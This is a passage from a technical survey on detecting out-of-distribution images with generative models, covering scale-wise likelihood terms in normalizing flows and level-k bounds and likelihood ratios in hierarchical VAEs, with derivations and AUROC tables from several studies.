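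A second experiment kept an image's $z_3$ and changed $z_1$ and $z_2$ by gradient ascent to maximise the total likelihood. The resulting images kept their global shape but were blurred and had lost their fine structure. Since $c_3$ could not change, the whole gain in likelihood came from $c_1$ and $c_2$, which shows that these two terms favour smooth images even when the object stays the same.

The third piece of evidence comes from comparing flows trained on different collections. The mean correlation between them was 0.99 for full likelihoods but only 0.26 for $c_3$. For the two Glows trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the sum $c_1 + c_2$ was very highly correlated between the models and varied over a much wider range than $c_3$, which explains why $c_3$ has so little influence on the total. The low correlation suggests that $c_3$ depends on the training data far more than the total does, as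 a novelty score should. But it could also reflect differences between any two training runs, and ruling that out would require comparing flows trained on the same images from different starting points.

None of these experiments shows that the flow gives *low* density to the $z_3$ of an unfamiliar object, and only a detection test can settle whether it does. The code can carry the shape of a house number and the third scale can still give it high density, just as a whole flow can give high density to unfamiliar images.

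### Detection results on plainly different images

Schirrmeister and colleagues fitted Glows to CIFAR-10 and scored images with each term separately. The novel images came from SVHN and from LSUN, a large collection of scene photographs. The AUROCs below are averages over three training runs.

| Score | SVHN | LSUN |
|---|---|---|
| Full log-likelihood | 8.8% | 69.3% |
| $c_1$ (16×16 grid) | 7.0% | 70.3% |
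| $c_2$ (8×8 grid) | 13.5% | 56.5% |
| $c_3$ (4×4 grid) | 92.9% | 82.8% |

On SVHN the last term, $c_3$, reverses the failure. The improvement appears only there, since $c_2$ ranks house numbers almost as badly as $c_1$ does. A count of dimensions, like the one Havtorn and colleagues used for hierarchical VAEs, explains why $c_3$ has little influence on the total, but it can't explain the difference between $c_2$ and $c_3$ because $z_2$ and $z_3$ both have 768 numbers.

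LSUN differs because the full likelihood already detected it somewhat better than chance. There $c_3$ added about 13 points, and $c_2$ was the worst of the three terms. On CIFAR-100, a near-distribution test, $c_3$ reached only 60.0%.

To save time, Schirrmeister and colleagues first trained a Glow on a million images from 80 Million Tiny Images and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. This complicates the results in the table, because they recommend $c_3$ for cases in which no such general collection is available. They found that fine-tuned flows did better than flows trained from scratch, but they measured detection in that comparison with the likelihood ratio. How well $c_3$ works in a flow trained only on CIFAR-10 remains open.

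The scale-by-scale table also covers only one direction, with no row for a flow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10. The full likelihood of such a flow detects CIFAR-10 well, at 98.3%, so a replacement score should do no worse.

The images that score highest by $c_3$ are less encouraging than the AUROCs. From a random set of 120,000 Tiny Images, Schirrmeister and colleagues picked the twelve with the highest full likelihood and the twelve with the highest $c_3$ under a Glow fitted to CIFAR-10. The top images by full likelihood were constant patches of colour. Those by $c_3$ were more varied, but they were not recognisably the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. Schirrmeister and colleagues call this result harder to interpret and conclude only that $c_3$ seems slightly less affected by smoothness. So $c_3$ can separate two image collections well without being a good measure of whether a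 single picture shows a familiar object.

### A test in which the objects stay the same

Schirrmeister and colleagues also tested medical images from BRATS, a collection of magnetic resonance scans of the brain. Each brain appears in four types of scan, called modalities, that show the same tissues with different contrasts. They treated one modality as familiar and the other three as novel. The AUROC for detecting the novel modalities was 53.3% with the full likelihood and 59.2% with $c_3$.

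They had expected a weak result because the novel scans still show brains, which leaves little for a score that isolates object-level content to detect. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment gives it limited support. A change of contrast alters low-level statistics, which dominate the full likelihood, yet the full likelihood detected the novel scans barely better than chance. Either the differences between the modalities happen to cancel in the likelihood, or this flow detects them poorly at any scale.

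### Flows that score the fine scales instead

Other researchers have split a flow's likelihood by scale for problems in which the novelty lies in the detail, and there the coarse term is the useless one. Dai and Seljak (2023), in *Multiscale Flow for Robust and Optimal Cosmological Analysis*, modelled maps of weak gravitational lensing, which show how matter between distant galaxies and the Earth distorts the galaxies' images. They used a wavelet transform, which repeatedly replaces a map by a half-size version, made by averaging 2×2 blocks, plus the details lost in the averaging. For a map of 512×512 pixels this gives

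$$\log p(x_{512}) = \log p(x_{64}) + \log p(x^d_{64} \mid x_{64}) + \log p(x^d_{128} \mid x_{128}) + \log p(x^d_{256} \mid x_{256})$$

where $x_n$ is the map at $n \times n$ pixels and $x^d_n$ is the detail needed to double its resolution. (The formula omits the cosmological parameters on which every term also depends.) A separate flow models each term, much as in *Wavelet Flow* (2020), an architecture for natural images that appeared independently.

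Dai and Seljak trained the model on simulated maps that contained only dark matter and tested it on maps that included the effects of gas and stars, which alter the distribution of matter mainly on small scales. The likelihood of the coarse 64×64 map did not distinguish the two kinds, but the three detail terms together detected the change with an AUROC of 84%. A consistency check reached 80% by comparing the coarse map's likelihood under the cosmological parameters that best fit all the scales with its likelihood under the parameters that best fit the coarse map alone. If the fine scales make the two fits differ, something in the map is missing from the simulations. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Cosmology with Scale-Dependent Normalizing Flows* (2025) extends this work to summary statistics that a network learns from maps smoothed to different degrees.

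In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) built a score for photographs that is nearly the complement of $c_3$. They blur an image with a Gaussian filter to get its low-frequency part $x_L$, then subtract that from the original to get the high-frequency part $x_H$. Their flow, CovariateFlow, models only $p(x_H \mid x_L)$. It is meant to detect faults in the image itself, such as noise, blur or a different camera, when the objects are familiar. They define a change of objects as a change in the distribution of $x_L$, and a sensor fault as a change in the distribution of $x_H$ given $x_L$.

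By this definition, $c_3$ and CovariateFlow should detect different kinds of novelty, so the choice between them depends on which kind an operator is more concerned about, though real shifts often involve both. CovariateFlow and Dai and Seljak's model separate coarse content from the rest more cleanly than Glow does, because they fix in advance what counts as coarse. In Glow, the network learns which numbers reach the third scale, and another flow with the same total likelihood could divide them differently.

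### Partial sums in other kinds of flow

A score can keep any parts of a log-likelihood where novelty is likely to show, not only scales. *Localized anomaly detection with a calorimeter normalizing flow* (Mendiratta, Weitz and Duarte, 2026) uses a flow trained on the showers of energy that single photons leave in a particle detector to look for a hypothetical particle that decays into two nearly overlapping photons. The two-photon showers differ from single-photon ones mainly in a few of the detector's 504 cells. With a threshold that flags one single-photon shower in a thousand, the full likelihood found under 5% of the signal for the heaviest particle when it decayed at or just behind the detector's front face. A score that sums squared latent values over small regions and takes the largest standardised sum found over 95%.

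Two of their controls bear on $c_3$. When they summed the flow's likelihood terms over the same small regions instead of the squared latent numbers, the score worked equally well, so the gain came from restricting the sum to those regions and not from the choice of term. But when they summed the likelihood terms over each of the detector's three layers, they found only 1 to 3% of the signal. Dividing a likelihood into three parts therefore helps only if the division matches the novelty. They also warn that each latent number's share of the log-determinant depends on the internal order of the flow, so a regional sum is not the likelihood of that region, although it can still serve as a score. The same caution applies to $c_3$ as a measure of how likely an image's coarse content is.

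In factory inspection, flows usually model features from a pretrained network instead of pixels. *U-Flow* (2022) makes its latent variables independent across scales as well as within each scale, which justifies combining evidence from all the scales. Using every scale instead of discarding some suits defects, which may be of any size.

A multi-scale design does not help if the score is still the full likelihood. *Multi-Resolution Continuous Normalizing Flows* (2021) reports that models trained on CIFAR-10 at several resolutions still gave SVHN higher likelihood than CIFAR-10, and that constant images scored highest. Li, Basri and Kluger (2025), in *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps*, trained a diffusion model whose likelihood bound is a sum over wavelet scales. The model fitted CIFAR-10 much better than Glow, at 2.35 bits per dimension.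 For detection, they summed the terms for all scales and measured how far the total was from its usual value, which gave an AUROC of 74% on SVHN. A version with a different multi-scale transform reached 71%. They did not report how well each scale's term performed alone.

### The larger flows of 2024 to 2026

Schirrmeister and colleagues chose a Glow that fits on one GPU, to match earlier work, and suggested testing newer flows later, which few people have done. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field, interest in flows declined around 2021 to 2022 as diffusion models and transformers became successful. Kim's review of remedies for flow-based detection credits Schirrmeister and colleagues with the likelihood ratio but leaves out $c_3$.

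*Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024) introduced TarFlow, which set a new record for image likelihood, and Apple followed with a high-resolution successor, STARFlow. Apparently no one has published a test of a scale-wise novelty score on either. TarFlow is a stack of transformer blocks that process image patches in sequence, with the order reversed from one block to the next. It has no coarse last scale like Glow's, so anyone who wanted a counterpart to $c_3$ would first have to choose which part of the network to score.

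The closest evidence comes from *The Signal in the Noise*, which tests a continuous flow, a model that carries an image to Gaussian noise along a smooth path. When the flow was trained on CIFAR-10, its likelihood was again a poor novelty score, with an AUROC of 10.5% on SVHN and 49.6% on celebrity faces. The flow's latent code has no scales, and the proposed score uses all 3,072 of its numbers. It checks whether they look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian, both in their distribution and in the absence of repeating patterns. This score reached 94.6% on SVHN and 67.1% on the faces. Like $c_3$, it gets its result on SVHN by leaving out most of what goes into the likelihood, in this case the determinant. Smooth images still cause errors, however. The flow does not turn large areas of constant background into Gaussian noise, even in CIFAR-10 photographs, so the score rates some smooth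 but familiar images as highly novel.

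## Scoring an image by the upper levels of a hierarchical VAE

The top level of a hierarchical VAE describes the whole image in outline, and each lower level adds detail. The model has no ready-made counterpart to a flow's final-scale score, so researchers make it rebuild the image from its upper levels and measure how well the result fits the original. Scoring the image by the KL divergence at the top level alone would measure only how unusual the top-level code is. An encoder might map a house number to an ordinary code, and the divergence would then be small however badly that code described the picture.

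### The level-k bound

*BIVA* (Maaløe et al., 2019) proposed this measure together with a new architecture, the Bidirectional-Inference Variational Autoencoder. BIVA splits the latent variable at each level into two parts, inferring one on the way up from the image and the other on the way down from the top. Skip connections from every level to all the levels below it help to prevent posterior collapse, in which upper levels stop carrying information about the image. In a 15-level model without these connections, only the lowest seven levels carried any information, while in BIVA all levels did. BIVA's likelihoods were also good for a VAE. On CIFAR-10 it reached 3.08 bits per dimension, against 3.35 for Glow.

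The bound is easiest to derive for a model with two levels, following the appendix that Havtorn and colleagues later wrote. The likelihood is an integral over both latent variables:

$$\log p(x) = \log \iint p(x \mid z_1)\,p(z_1 \mid z_2)\,p(z_2)\,dz_1\,dz_2$$

Multiplying and dividing by $q(z_2 \mid x)$, an approximate posterior for the top level only, changes nothing:

$$\log p(x) = \log \iint q(z_2 \mid x)\,p(z_1 \mid z_2)\,\frac{p(x \mid z_1)\,p(z_2)}{q(z_2 \mid x)}\,dz_1\,dz_2$$

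The two factors in front of the fraction now describe a way of drawing latent variables: infer $z_2$ from the image, then draw $z_1$ from the model's own prediction given $z_2$. The integral is the average of the fraction over such draws. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so moving the logarithm inside gives a lower bound:

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p(z_1 \mid z_2)\,q(z_2 \mid x)}\!\left[\log \frac{p(x \mid z_1)\,p(z_2)}{q(z_2 \mid x)}\right] = \mathcal{L}^{>1}(x)$$

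The ordinary ELBO differs from $\mathcal{L}^{>1}$ only in its treatment of $z_1$. It draws $z_1$ from a distribution computed from the image, so the ratio of the conditional prior to that distribution appears inside the logarithm. $\mathcal{L}^{>1}$ draws $z_1$ from the conditional prior, so that ratio equals one and drops out.

A bottom-up encoder supplies $q(z_1 \mid x)$ and $q(z_2 \mid z_1)$, but not $q(z_2 \mid x)$, so Havtorn and colleagues compute the mean of $q(z_1 \mid x)$ and feed it to the next layer. This turns the lower part of the encoder into an ordinary deterministic network. The bound still holds because the derivation works for any distribution over $z_2$ that covers the same values as the prior, though a poor choice makes the bound looser.

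For a model with $L$ levels, write $z_{\le k}$ for the $k$ lowest latent variables and $z_{>k}$ for the rest. The same steps give the level-$k$ bound:

$$\mathcal{L}^{>k}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p(z_{\le k} \mid z_{>k})\,q(z_{>k} \mid x)}\!\left[\log \frac{p(x \mid z)\,p(z_{>k})}{q(z_{>k} \mid x)}\right]$$

With $k = 0$ it is the ordinary ELBO. Like the ELBO, it splits into a reconstruction term and a KL divergence:

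$$\mathcal{L}^{>k}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(q(z_{>k} \mid x)\,\|\,p(z_{>k})\right)$$

The divergence covers only the upper levels, which removes the large contribution of the lowest one. The reconstruction term now depends on lower-level detail sampled from the conditional prior rather than inferred from the image, so it usually falls by much more than the divergence shrinks. Havtorn and colleagues found $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$ below the ELBO in every case they observed. They note that this need not hold in general, since an encoder could in principle infer the lower levels of some image so badly that sampling them from the conditional prior would give a higher bound.

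### Faces rebuilt from the upper levels

The bound is useful for detecting novelty only if the upper levels keep an image's characteristic features and the conditional priors replace the rest with something typical of the training data. Maaløe and colleagues illustrated this with a 20-level BIVA trained on celebrity faces. They inferred the upper levels from a photograph and drew the rest from the prior, starting with the lowest 12 levels and going up to the lowest 19. The more levels they drew from the prior, the more the generated face could differ from the photograph.

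When Havtorn and colleagues reconstruct a face with sunglasses from progressively higher levels of the model, the sunglasses first become ordinary glasses and then disappear. Among celebrity portraits, ordinary glasses are more common than sunglasses, and faces without either are more common still. In another example, a man with long hair becomes a long-haired woman. Havtorn and colleagues interpret these changes as a drift toward the nearest common type of image. *Learning Joint Latent Space EBM Prior Model for Multi-layer Generator* (2023) reports the same result for a pair of sunglasses in a BIVA with a modified prior.

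The same drift affects unfamiliar images. A hierarchical VAE trained on clothing reconstructs handwritten digits well when it infers all its levels. But when Havtorn and colleagues drew the lower levels from the conditional prior, the digits looked increasingly like clothing. Clothing images also lost some detail, but less.

These are a few selected pictures, and they also show a weakness. The long-haired man belongs to the training distribution but is unusual within it, so the rebuilt image matches him poorly. A score based on such reconstructions will penalise unusual images from the training distribution along with novel ones. The reconstructions also depend on the size of the upper levels. In *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) rebuilt CIFAR-10 photographs from the top level of a three-level model. The results were almost uninformative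 when the top level had only two numbers, and larger top levels recovered progressively more of the picture.

### The first detection test

Maaløe and colleagues tested the bound on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the pair on which Glow had failed. They trained a 15-level BIVA on CIFAR-10 and computed the average bound for both test sets, in bits per dimension, at several values of $k$.

| Test images | $k=0$ (ELBO) | $k=9$ | $k=11$ | $k=13$ |
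|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 20.93 | 35.34 | 79.36 |
| SVHN | 2.28 | 26.76 | 58.82 | 121.04 |

As usual, the ELBO wrongly rates the house numbers as more likely. With nine or more levels drawn from the prior, the order is correct. Maaløe and colleagues take this as a sign that BIVA uses high-level content to distinguish the collections. They report a similar benefit for celebrity faces but give no figures.

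The bounds in the last three columns are almost worthless as estimates of likelihood, since all of them are far above the 8 bits per value of uncompressed storage. Xiao and colleagues objected that BIVA improves the ranking but makes the likelihood estimates much worse. This objection matters less for novelty detection, which needs only a good ranking. Maaløe and colleagues left a more serious gap by reporting averages and a few histograms but no AUROC, so their table does not show how often the bound misranks individual images.

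Maaløe and colleagues also trained a 6-level BIVA on black-and-white clothing images. Its ordinary ELBO, without modification, was higher for clothing than for digits, averaging −94.05 and −128.60 nats respectively. The plain hierarchical VAE of Havtorn and colleagues instead gave digits the higher likelihood. The two models have different architectures, and their images were also prepared differently. Maaløe and colleagues converted each image to black and white once, while Havtorn and colleagues redrew the black and white pixels at random from the original grey levels throughout training. Clothing has many intermediate greys, which makes its redrawn pixels especially unpredictable, so the preparation alone may account for much of the disagreement.

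### From the bound to a likelihood ratio

When Havtorn and colleagues applied the level-$k$ bound to their own models, a higher $k$ generally improved detection, but the scores of familiar and novel images never stopped overlapping. They traced this to the likelihood itself, which the bound still contains. To see where it enters, write the distribution from which the bound draws its latent variables as

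$$r_k(z \mid x) = p(z_{\le k} \mid z_{>k})\,q(z_{>k} \mid x)$$

Multiplying the numerator and denominator of the fraction inside $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$ by $p(z_{\le k} \mid z_{>k})$ turns the numerator into $p(x, z)$ and the denominator into $r_k(z \mid x)$. The level-$k$ bound is therefore an ordinary ELBO with $r_k$ in place of $q$. The gap between any ELBO and the log-likelihood is the KL divergence from the approximate posterior to the true one, so

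$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \log p(x) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\right)$$

$$\mathcal{L}^{>k}(x) = \log p(x) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(r_k(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\right)$$

Havtorn and colleagues define their score as the difference between the two, and $\log p(x)$ cancels:

$$\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}^{>k}(x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(r_k(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\right) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\right)$$

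The divergence of $r_k$ from the true posterior measures how badly the model infers the latent variables when it gets information about the image only through its upper levels. For a familiar image, the conditional priors have learned which details usually accompany a given outline, so $r_k$ is fairly close to the true posterior. If a model trained on clothing is given a digit, its priors don't predict the digit's lower-level details, so $r_k$ is far from the true posterior and the score is high.

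The divergence of $q$ measures the ordinary error of the encoder, which is a nuisance here. Havtorn and colleagues remove it by importance sampling. They replace the ELBO with a tighter bound that draws $S$ samples of the latent variables and averages the fractions before taking the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_S(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\log \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{p(x, z^{(s)})}{q(z^{(s)} \mid x)}\right]$$

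As $S$ grows, $\mathcal{L}_S$ approaches $\log p(x)$, the encoder's error disappears, and the score approaches the divergence of $r_k$. *Resultant* (2024), a later analysis of likelihood-based detectors, defines the score directly as this divergence. Only the ELBO can be tightened this way, because if $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$ were also tightened with more samples, it too would approach $\log p(x)$, and the score would shrink to zero for every image.

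That limit also shows that "likelihood ratio" is a somewhat loose name. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) describes the classical test as fitting a model's parameters to the new data and comparing the resulting likelihood with that of the original parameters. The two quantities in $\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}$ are bounds on the same likelihood, so their difference reflects how well two inference procedures work and includes no rival hypothesis about where the image came from.

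The algebra of Havtorn and colleagues correctly shows that their score measures divergence only in the latent space, but their conclusion that it avoids the problems of pixel likelihood is slightly too strong. The true posterior $p(z \mid x)$ is proportional to $p(x \mid z)\,p(z)$, so the decoder's pixel likelihood still determines how divergence from it is measured. If the decoder heavily penalises small errors in texture, the divergence will be large for any image with unpredictable texture, including a familiar one.

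Both bounds are estimated from random samples, so the score is random too. Havtorn and colleagues expected the noise in the two bounds to be positively correlated, because the bounds share $\log p(x)$ and part of the KL divergence. Subtracting one bound from the other would then cancel some of the noise. Drawing more samples reduces the rest.

### A worked example

The cancellation is easier to see in the average bounds below, which Havtorn and colleagues report in bits per dimension for three models. The plain model is their bottom-up hierarchical VAE, and the BIVA is their own ten-level version. The last two columns show the differences.

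| Model and test images | ELBO | $\mathcal{L}^{>1}$ | $\mathcal{L}^{>2}$ | $\mathrm{LLR}^{>1}$ | $\mathrm{LLR}^{>2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, trained on clothing: clothing | 0.420 | 0.476 | 0.579 | 0.056 | 0.159 |
| Plain, trained on clothing: digits | 0.317 | 0.601 | 0.881 | 0.284 | 0.564 |
| Plain, trained on CIFAR-10: CIFAR-10 | 3.74 | 17.8 | 54.3 | 14.1 | 50.6 |
| Plain, trained on CIFAR-10: SVHN | 2.62 | 10.2 | 64.0 | 7.6 | 61.4 |
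| BIVA, trained on CIFAR-10: CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 8.74 | 19.7 | 5.3 | 16.2 |
| BIVA, trained on CIFAR-10: SVHN | 2.35 | 6.62 | 25.1 | 4.3 | 22.8 |

Each clothing or digit image has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values. When the model infers all three levels, an average clothing image takes $0.420 \times 784$, or about 329 bits, to encode, and an average digit takes about 249. Digits therefore look more familiar by the ELBO. When the model draws $z_1$ from the prior and relies on the 24 numbers in the two upper levels, clothing takes about 373 bits and a digit about 471. The score is the difference, 44 bits for clothing and 223 bits for a digit. One can read it as the number of bits the model saves by inferring $z_1$ from the image. The saving is small for clothing because the upper levels already predict most of what $z_1$ would add.

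The level-1 bound separates the two collections by 0.125 bits per dimension in the right direction, and the ELBO separates them by 0.103 in the wrong direction. Subtracting the ELBO adds its error to the margin, which grows to 0.228. So the ratio helps most where the ELBO fails badly, and it can be expected to hurt where the ELBO already works.

In the averages that Maaløe and colleagues reported for their clothing model, the ELBO already gave digits a lower likelihood than clothing. With $k = 2$, the difference between the two bounds is about 13 nats for clothing and under 2 for digits, so the ratio would rank digits as more familiar. With $k = 4$ the order is correct, at about 134 nats for clothing and 167 for digits. Maaløe and colleagues did not compute these differences, and averages don't show how much the scores for clothing and digits overlap, but a reversal this large means the ratio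 is not a safe replacement for the ELBO at every level.

The choice of level matters for colour images too. With $k = 1$, both models trained on CIFAR-10 repeat the original failure, giving photographs a higher average score than house numbers. With $k = 2$ the order is correct. Apparently the second level still stores enough generic detail to describe a house number compactly. A larger average gap does not guarantee better separation. For the clothing model, the gap between digits and clothing grows from 0.228 bits per dimension at $k = 1$ to 0.405 at $k = 2$, but $k = 1$ separated individual images better.

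### Detection results

Havtorn and colleagues trained each model on the training images of one collection and mixed that collection's test images with an equal number from another. They reported the value of $k$ that gave the highest AUROC. The figures below are for the plain model with 1,000 importance samples.

| Score | Clothing against digits | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO | 26.8% | 8.3% |
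| $\mathcal{L}^{>1}$ | 59.3% | 9.7% |
| $\mathcal{L}^{>2}$ | 71.2% | 69.3% |
| Best likelihood ratio | 98.6% ($k=1$) | 81.1% ($k=2$) |

(Their main table gives 53.3% instead of 71.2% for $\mathcal{L}^{>2}$ on digits. The other two measures in that row are the same in both places, and the text calls $\mathcal{L}^{>2}$ the best of the plain bounds, so 53.3% looks like a misprint.)

On digits, the ratio turns a failing detector into a nearly perfect one, with an AUROC of 96.4% from a single sample and 98.4%, the headline figure, from 250. Importance sampling therefore makes only a modest difference on this pair, as expected if the encoder's own error is small compared with the error of $r_k$.

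House numbers are harder to detect. The plain model reached 81.1%, and a threshold that caught 80% of the house numbers would also have flagged 39% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The ten-level BIVA reached 89.1% and reduced those false alarms to 17%. BIVA also fitted CIFAR-10 better, at 3.46 bits per dimension against 3.74, and Havtorn and colleagues suggest that larger models with better likelihoods might detect novelty better. Two models are weak evidence for that trend. In flows, a better fit did not reliably improve detection, though that evidence concerns the full likelihood, not a ratio.

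*Learning Joint Latent Space EBM Prior Model for Multi-layer Generator*, by a separate group, repeated the BIVA experiment. A BIVA trained on CIFAR-10 obtained an AUROC on SVHN of 6.6% with the ELBO, 30.7% with $\mathcal{L}^{>3}$, 43.6% with $\mathcal{L}^{>6}$ and 86.6% with $\mathcal{L}^{>9}$. The ratio at $k = 9$ reached 88.5%, very close to the 89.1% of Havtorn and colleagues, so the overall level of performance replicates. Most of the improvement came from discarding the lower levels. Taking a ratio added only two points, compared with twelve in the plain model at $k = 2$. The paper then replaced BIVA's Gaussian prior with a more flexible energy-based model that reweights all the levels jointly, and reached 92.7% with an adapted ratio.

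Havtorn and colleagues also tested their clothing model on four more collections of small greyscale images: letters in assorted typefaces (notMNIST), Japanese characters (KMNIST), characters from many alphabets (Omniglot) and photographs of toys (SmallNORB). They also swapped dark and light in the Omniglot and SmallNORB images, because the mostly white originals were too easy to tell from clothing.

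| Novel images | ELBO | Best likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| notMNIST | 91.6% | 99.8% |
| KMNIST | 69.0% | 97.4% |
| Omniglot | 89.8% | 100% |
| Omniglot, inverted | 26.1% | 95.4% |
| SmallNORB | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| SmallNORB, inverted | 96.5% | 94.1% |

The ratio never fell below 94%, while the ELBO ranged from far worse than chance to nearly perfect. This consistency is the strongest point in the ratio's favour, because an operator cannot know in advance what kind of novel image will turn up. The ratio did worse than the ELBO only on the inverted toys, by about two points. The ELBO was already good there, so the drop is consistent with how the subtraction works. As a control, scoring the clothing test images against the clothing training images gave 48.8%, roughly chance, so the score was not just detecting images that the model had not trained on. The novel collections all differ plainly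 from clothing, so they are far-distribution tests.

### Likelihood regret, the closest rival

Xiao and colleagues had proposed another score for VAEs a year earlier, which also subtracts one bound from another. They take a trained VAE, keep its decoder fixed and refit the approximate posterior to a single test image until the ELBO for that image stops improving. The likelihood regret is the improvement:

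$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \max_{\tau}\, \mathcal{L}(x; \tau) - \mathcal{L}(x; \tau_{\text{enc}})$$

Here $\tau$ is the mean and variance of the approximate posterior, and $\tau_{\text{enc}}$ is the trained encoder's output. The regret should be small for a familiar image, because the encoder's output is already close to the best possible, and larger for a novel image, which is unlike those the encoder was trained on. In practice Xiao and colleagues refit the encoder's weights, which worked slightly better than adjusting the mean and variance directly.

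The decoder has to stay fixed because a network with enough freedom can overfit any single image, familiar or not. Refitting the encoder and decoder together lowered the AUROC to 12.4% for clothing against digits and 19.5% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

Since both terms of the regret are bounds on the same $\log p(x)$, it cancels here as well, and what remains is again a difference between two KL divergences:

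$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(q_{\text{enc}}\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\right) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(q_{\text{refit}}\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\right)$$

A larger encoder error raises the regret of Xiao and colleagues, making an image look more novel, but lowers the $\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}$ of Havtorn and colleagues, making it look less novel. If foreign images do cause larger encoder errors, a single-sample $\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}$ loses some of its ability to detect them. That may be why importance sampling, which removes the encoder's error, raised the AUROC on digits from 96.4% to 98.4%.

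The two methods detect novelty about equally well on the shared tests. Likelihood regret reached 98.8% on clothing against digits and 87.5% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 98.4% and 89.1% for the ratio. The comparison is loose because Xiao and colleagues used a VAE with a single latent variable, while Havtorn and colleagues needed a BIVA to reach 89.1%. Their plain hierarchical model reached 81.1%, which is lower than the regret. Xiao and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 model on scenes from LSUN and on celebrity faces, where the regret reached only 69.1% and 71.4%, which they attribute to the similar textures of those photographs. Havtorn and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 models on no novel images except SVHN, so their paper does not show whether the upper levels would do better on scenes and faces.

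Their comparison table also lists an ensemble of five Glow models, for which Choi and colleagues had reported 100% on SVHN. The method scores an image partly by how much its likelihood varies across the five models. The table gives only 62.8% for the same method with PixelCNN models.

### What the scores cost to compute

The stronger argument for the ratio is that it is fast to compute. Havtorn and colleagues evaluate every level of a model with $L$ levels in $L - 1$ forward passes through the encoder and decoder, with no gradients or retraining. The computation in one pass grows in proportion to the number of input values and the number of levels. A batch can mix familiar and novel images, so a graphics processor can score many at once.

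Likelihood regret requires a separate optimisation for each image, which prevents this kind of batching. Xiao and colleagues report that the optimisation took less than 0.3 seconds per image, about as long as a good estimate of the likelihood, and consider the overhead acceptable. Havtorn and colleagues reply that refitting the encoder would take far more computation for the deep hierarchical models that complex images require. Their own best result uses 250 importance samples, so the decoder has to evaluate 250 draws of the latent variables for each image. The single-sample version of their score takes less computation and reaches 96.4%. Their plain model took about two days to train on a single consumer graphics card, and the BIVA about a week.

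### Limits that the authors acknowledge

Every score of this kind relies on novel images differing from the training data in high-level content. Havtorn and colleagues say such a score would probably fail on images that differ only in low-level statistics. For example, a camera fault that adds a faint regular pattern might leave the upper levels unaffected. If the conditional priors then missed the pattern by only a few bits, the score would barely change.

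For such cases they propose a complementary bound, $\mathcal{L}^{<l}$, which exchanges the roles of the levels. It infers the lower levels from the image and draws level $l$ and everything above it from the prior. Following the same steps as before, it should read

$$\mathcal{L}^{<l}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p(z_{\ge l})\,q(z_{<l} \mid x)}\!\left[\log \frac{p(x \mid z)\,p(z_{<l} \mid z_{\ge l})}{q(z_{<l} \mid x)}\right]$$

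(The printed formula has the joint density $p(x, z)$ instead of $p(x \mid z)$, which would count the prior twice.) Because the upper levels now come from the prior regardless of the image, they predict the lower levels poorly, and the bound depends heavily on how unusual the lower-level code is. They also suggest subtracting $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$ from $\mathcal{L}^{<l}$ for a more general ratio, but they tested neither proposal. The two bounds are easy to confuse, and Williamson and colleagues summarise $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$ as drawing the higher levels from the prior, which describes the complementary bound.

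The method also needs a hierarchy in which each level generates the one below through a conditional prior. *Learning Hierarchical Features with Joint Latent Space Energy-Based Prior* (2023) studies models whose levels instead enter the decoder at different depths, and reports that the ratio is hard to apply to them directly. Its substitute, an unnormalised log-posterior, scored 89.7% on clothing against digits, compared with 98.4% for the ratio.

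Havtorn and colleagues leave open whether the method suits models with top-down inference. The bound would be easier to compute in such a model, because the upper levels are available without passing through the lower ones, so the deterministic shortcut is unnecessary. They worry that $z_L$ may capture less of what an image shows when it does not depend on the levels below, but they allow that the flexible network layers between the image and $z_L$ might make up for the loss. BIVA does not settle the question because its inference runs in both directions. The answer matters for their hope that larger models would detect novelty better, since two of the three large models they cite in support, NVAE and the Very Deep VAE, use top-down inference.

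## The view that upper levels must first be made informative

A larger hierarchical VAE can detect novelty better only if its upper levels describe the image, and ordinary training often leaves them uninformative. In this failure, called posterior collapse, the approximate posterior of an upper level matches the prior, so the encoder produces the same distribution over that level's numbers for every image. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with An Adaptive Likelihood Ratio on Informative Hierarchical VAE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) accept the reasoning behind the level-$k$ likelihood ratio but argue that collapse limits how well it works. They change both the training objective and the score.

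Havtorn and colleagues had already added skip connections between levels and used "free bits", a scheme that leaves the first few units of a level's KL divergence unpenalised. So the dispute is about whether such precautions are enough.

### Why training can empty a level

Li and colleagues take the KL divergence in the ELBO and split the part that belongs to the levels above $k$, averaged over the training images. Write $q(z_{>k})$ for the aggregate posterior, which is the distribution of upper-level codes over the whole training set. Multiplying and dividing by it inside the logarithm gives

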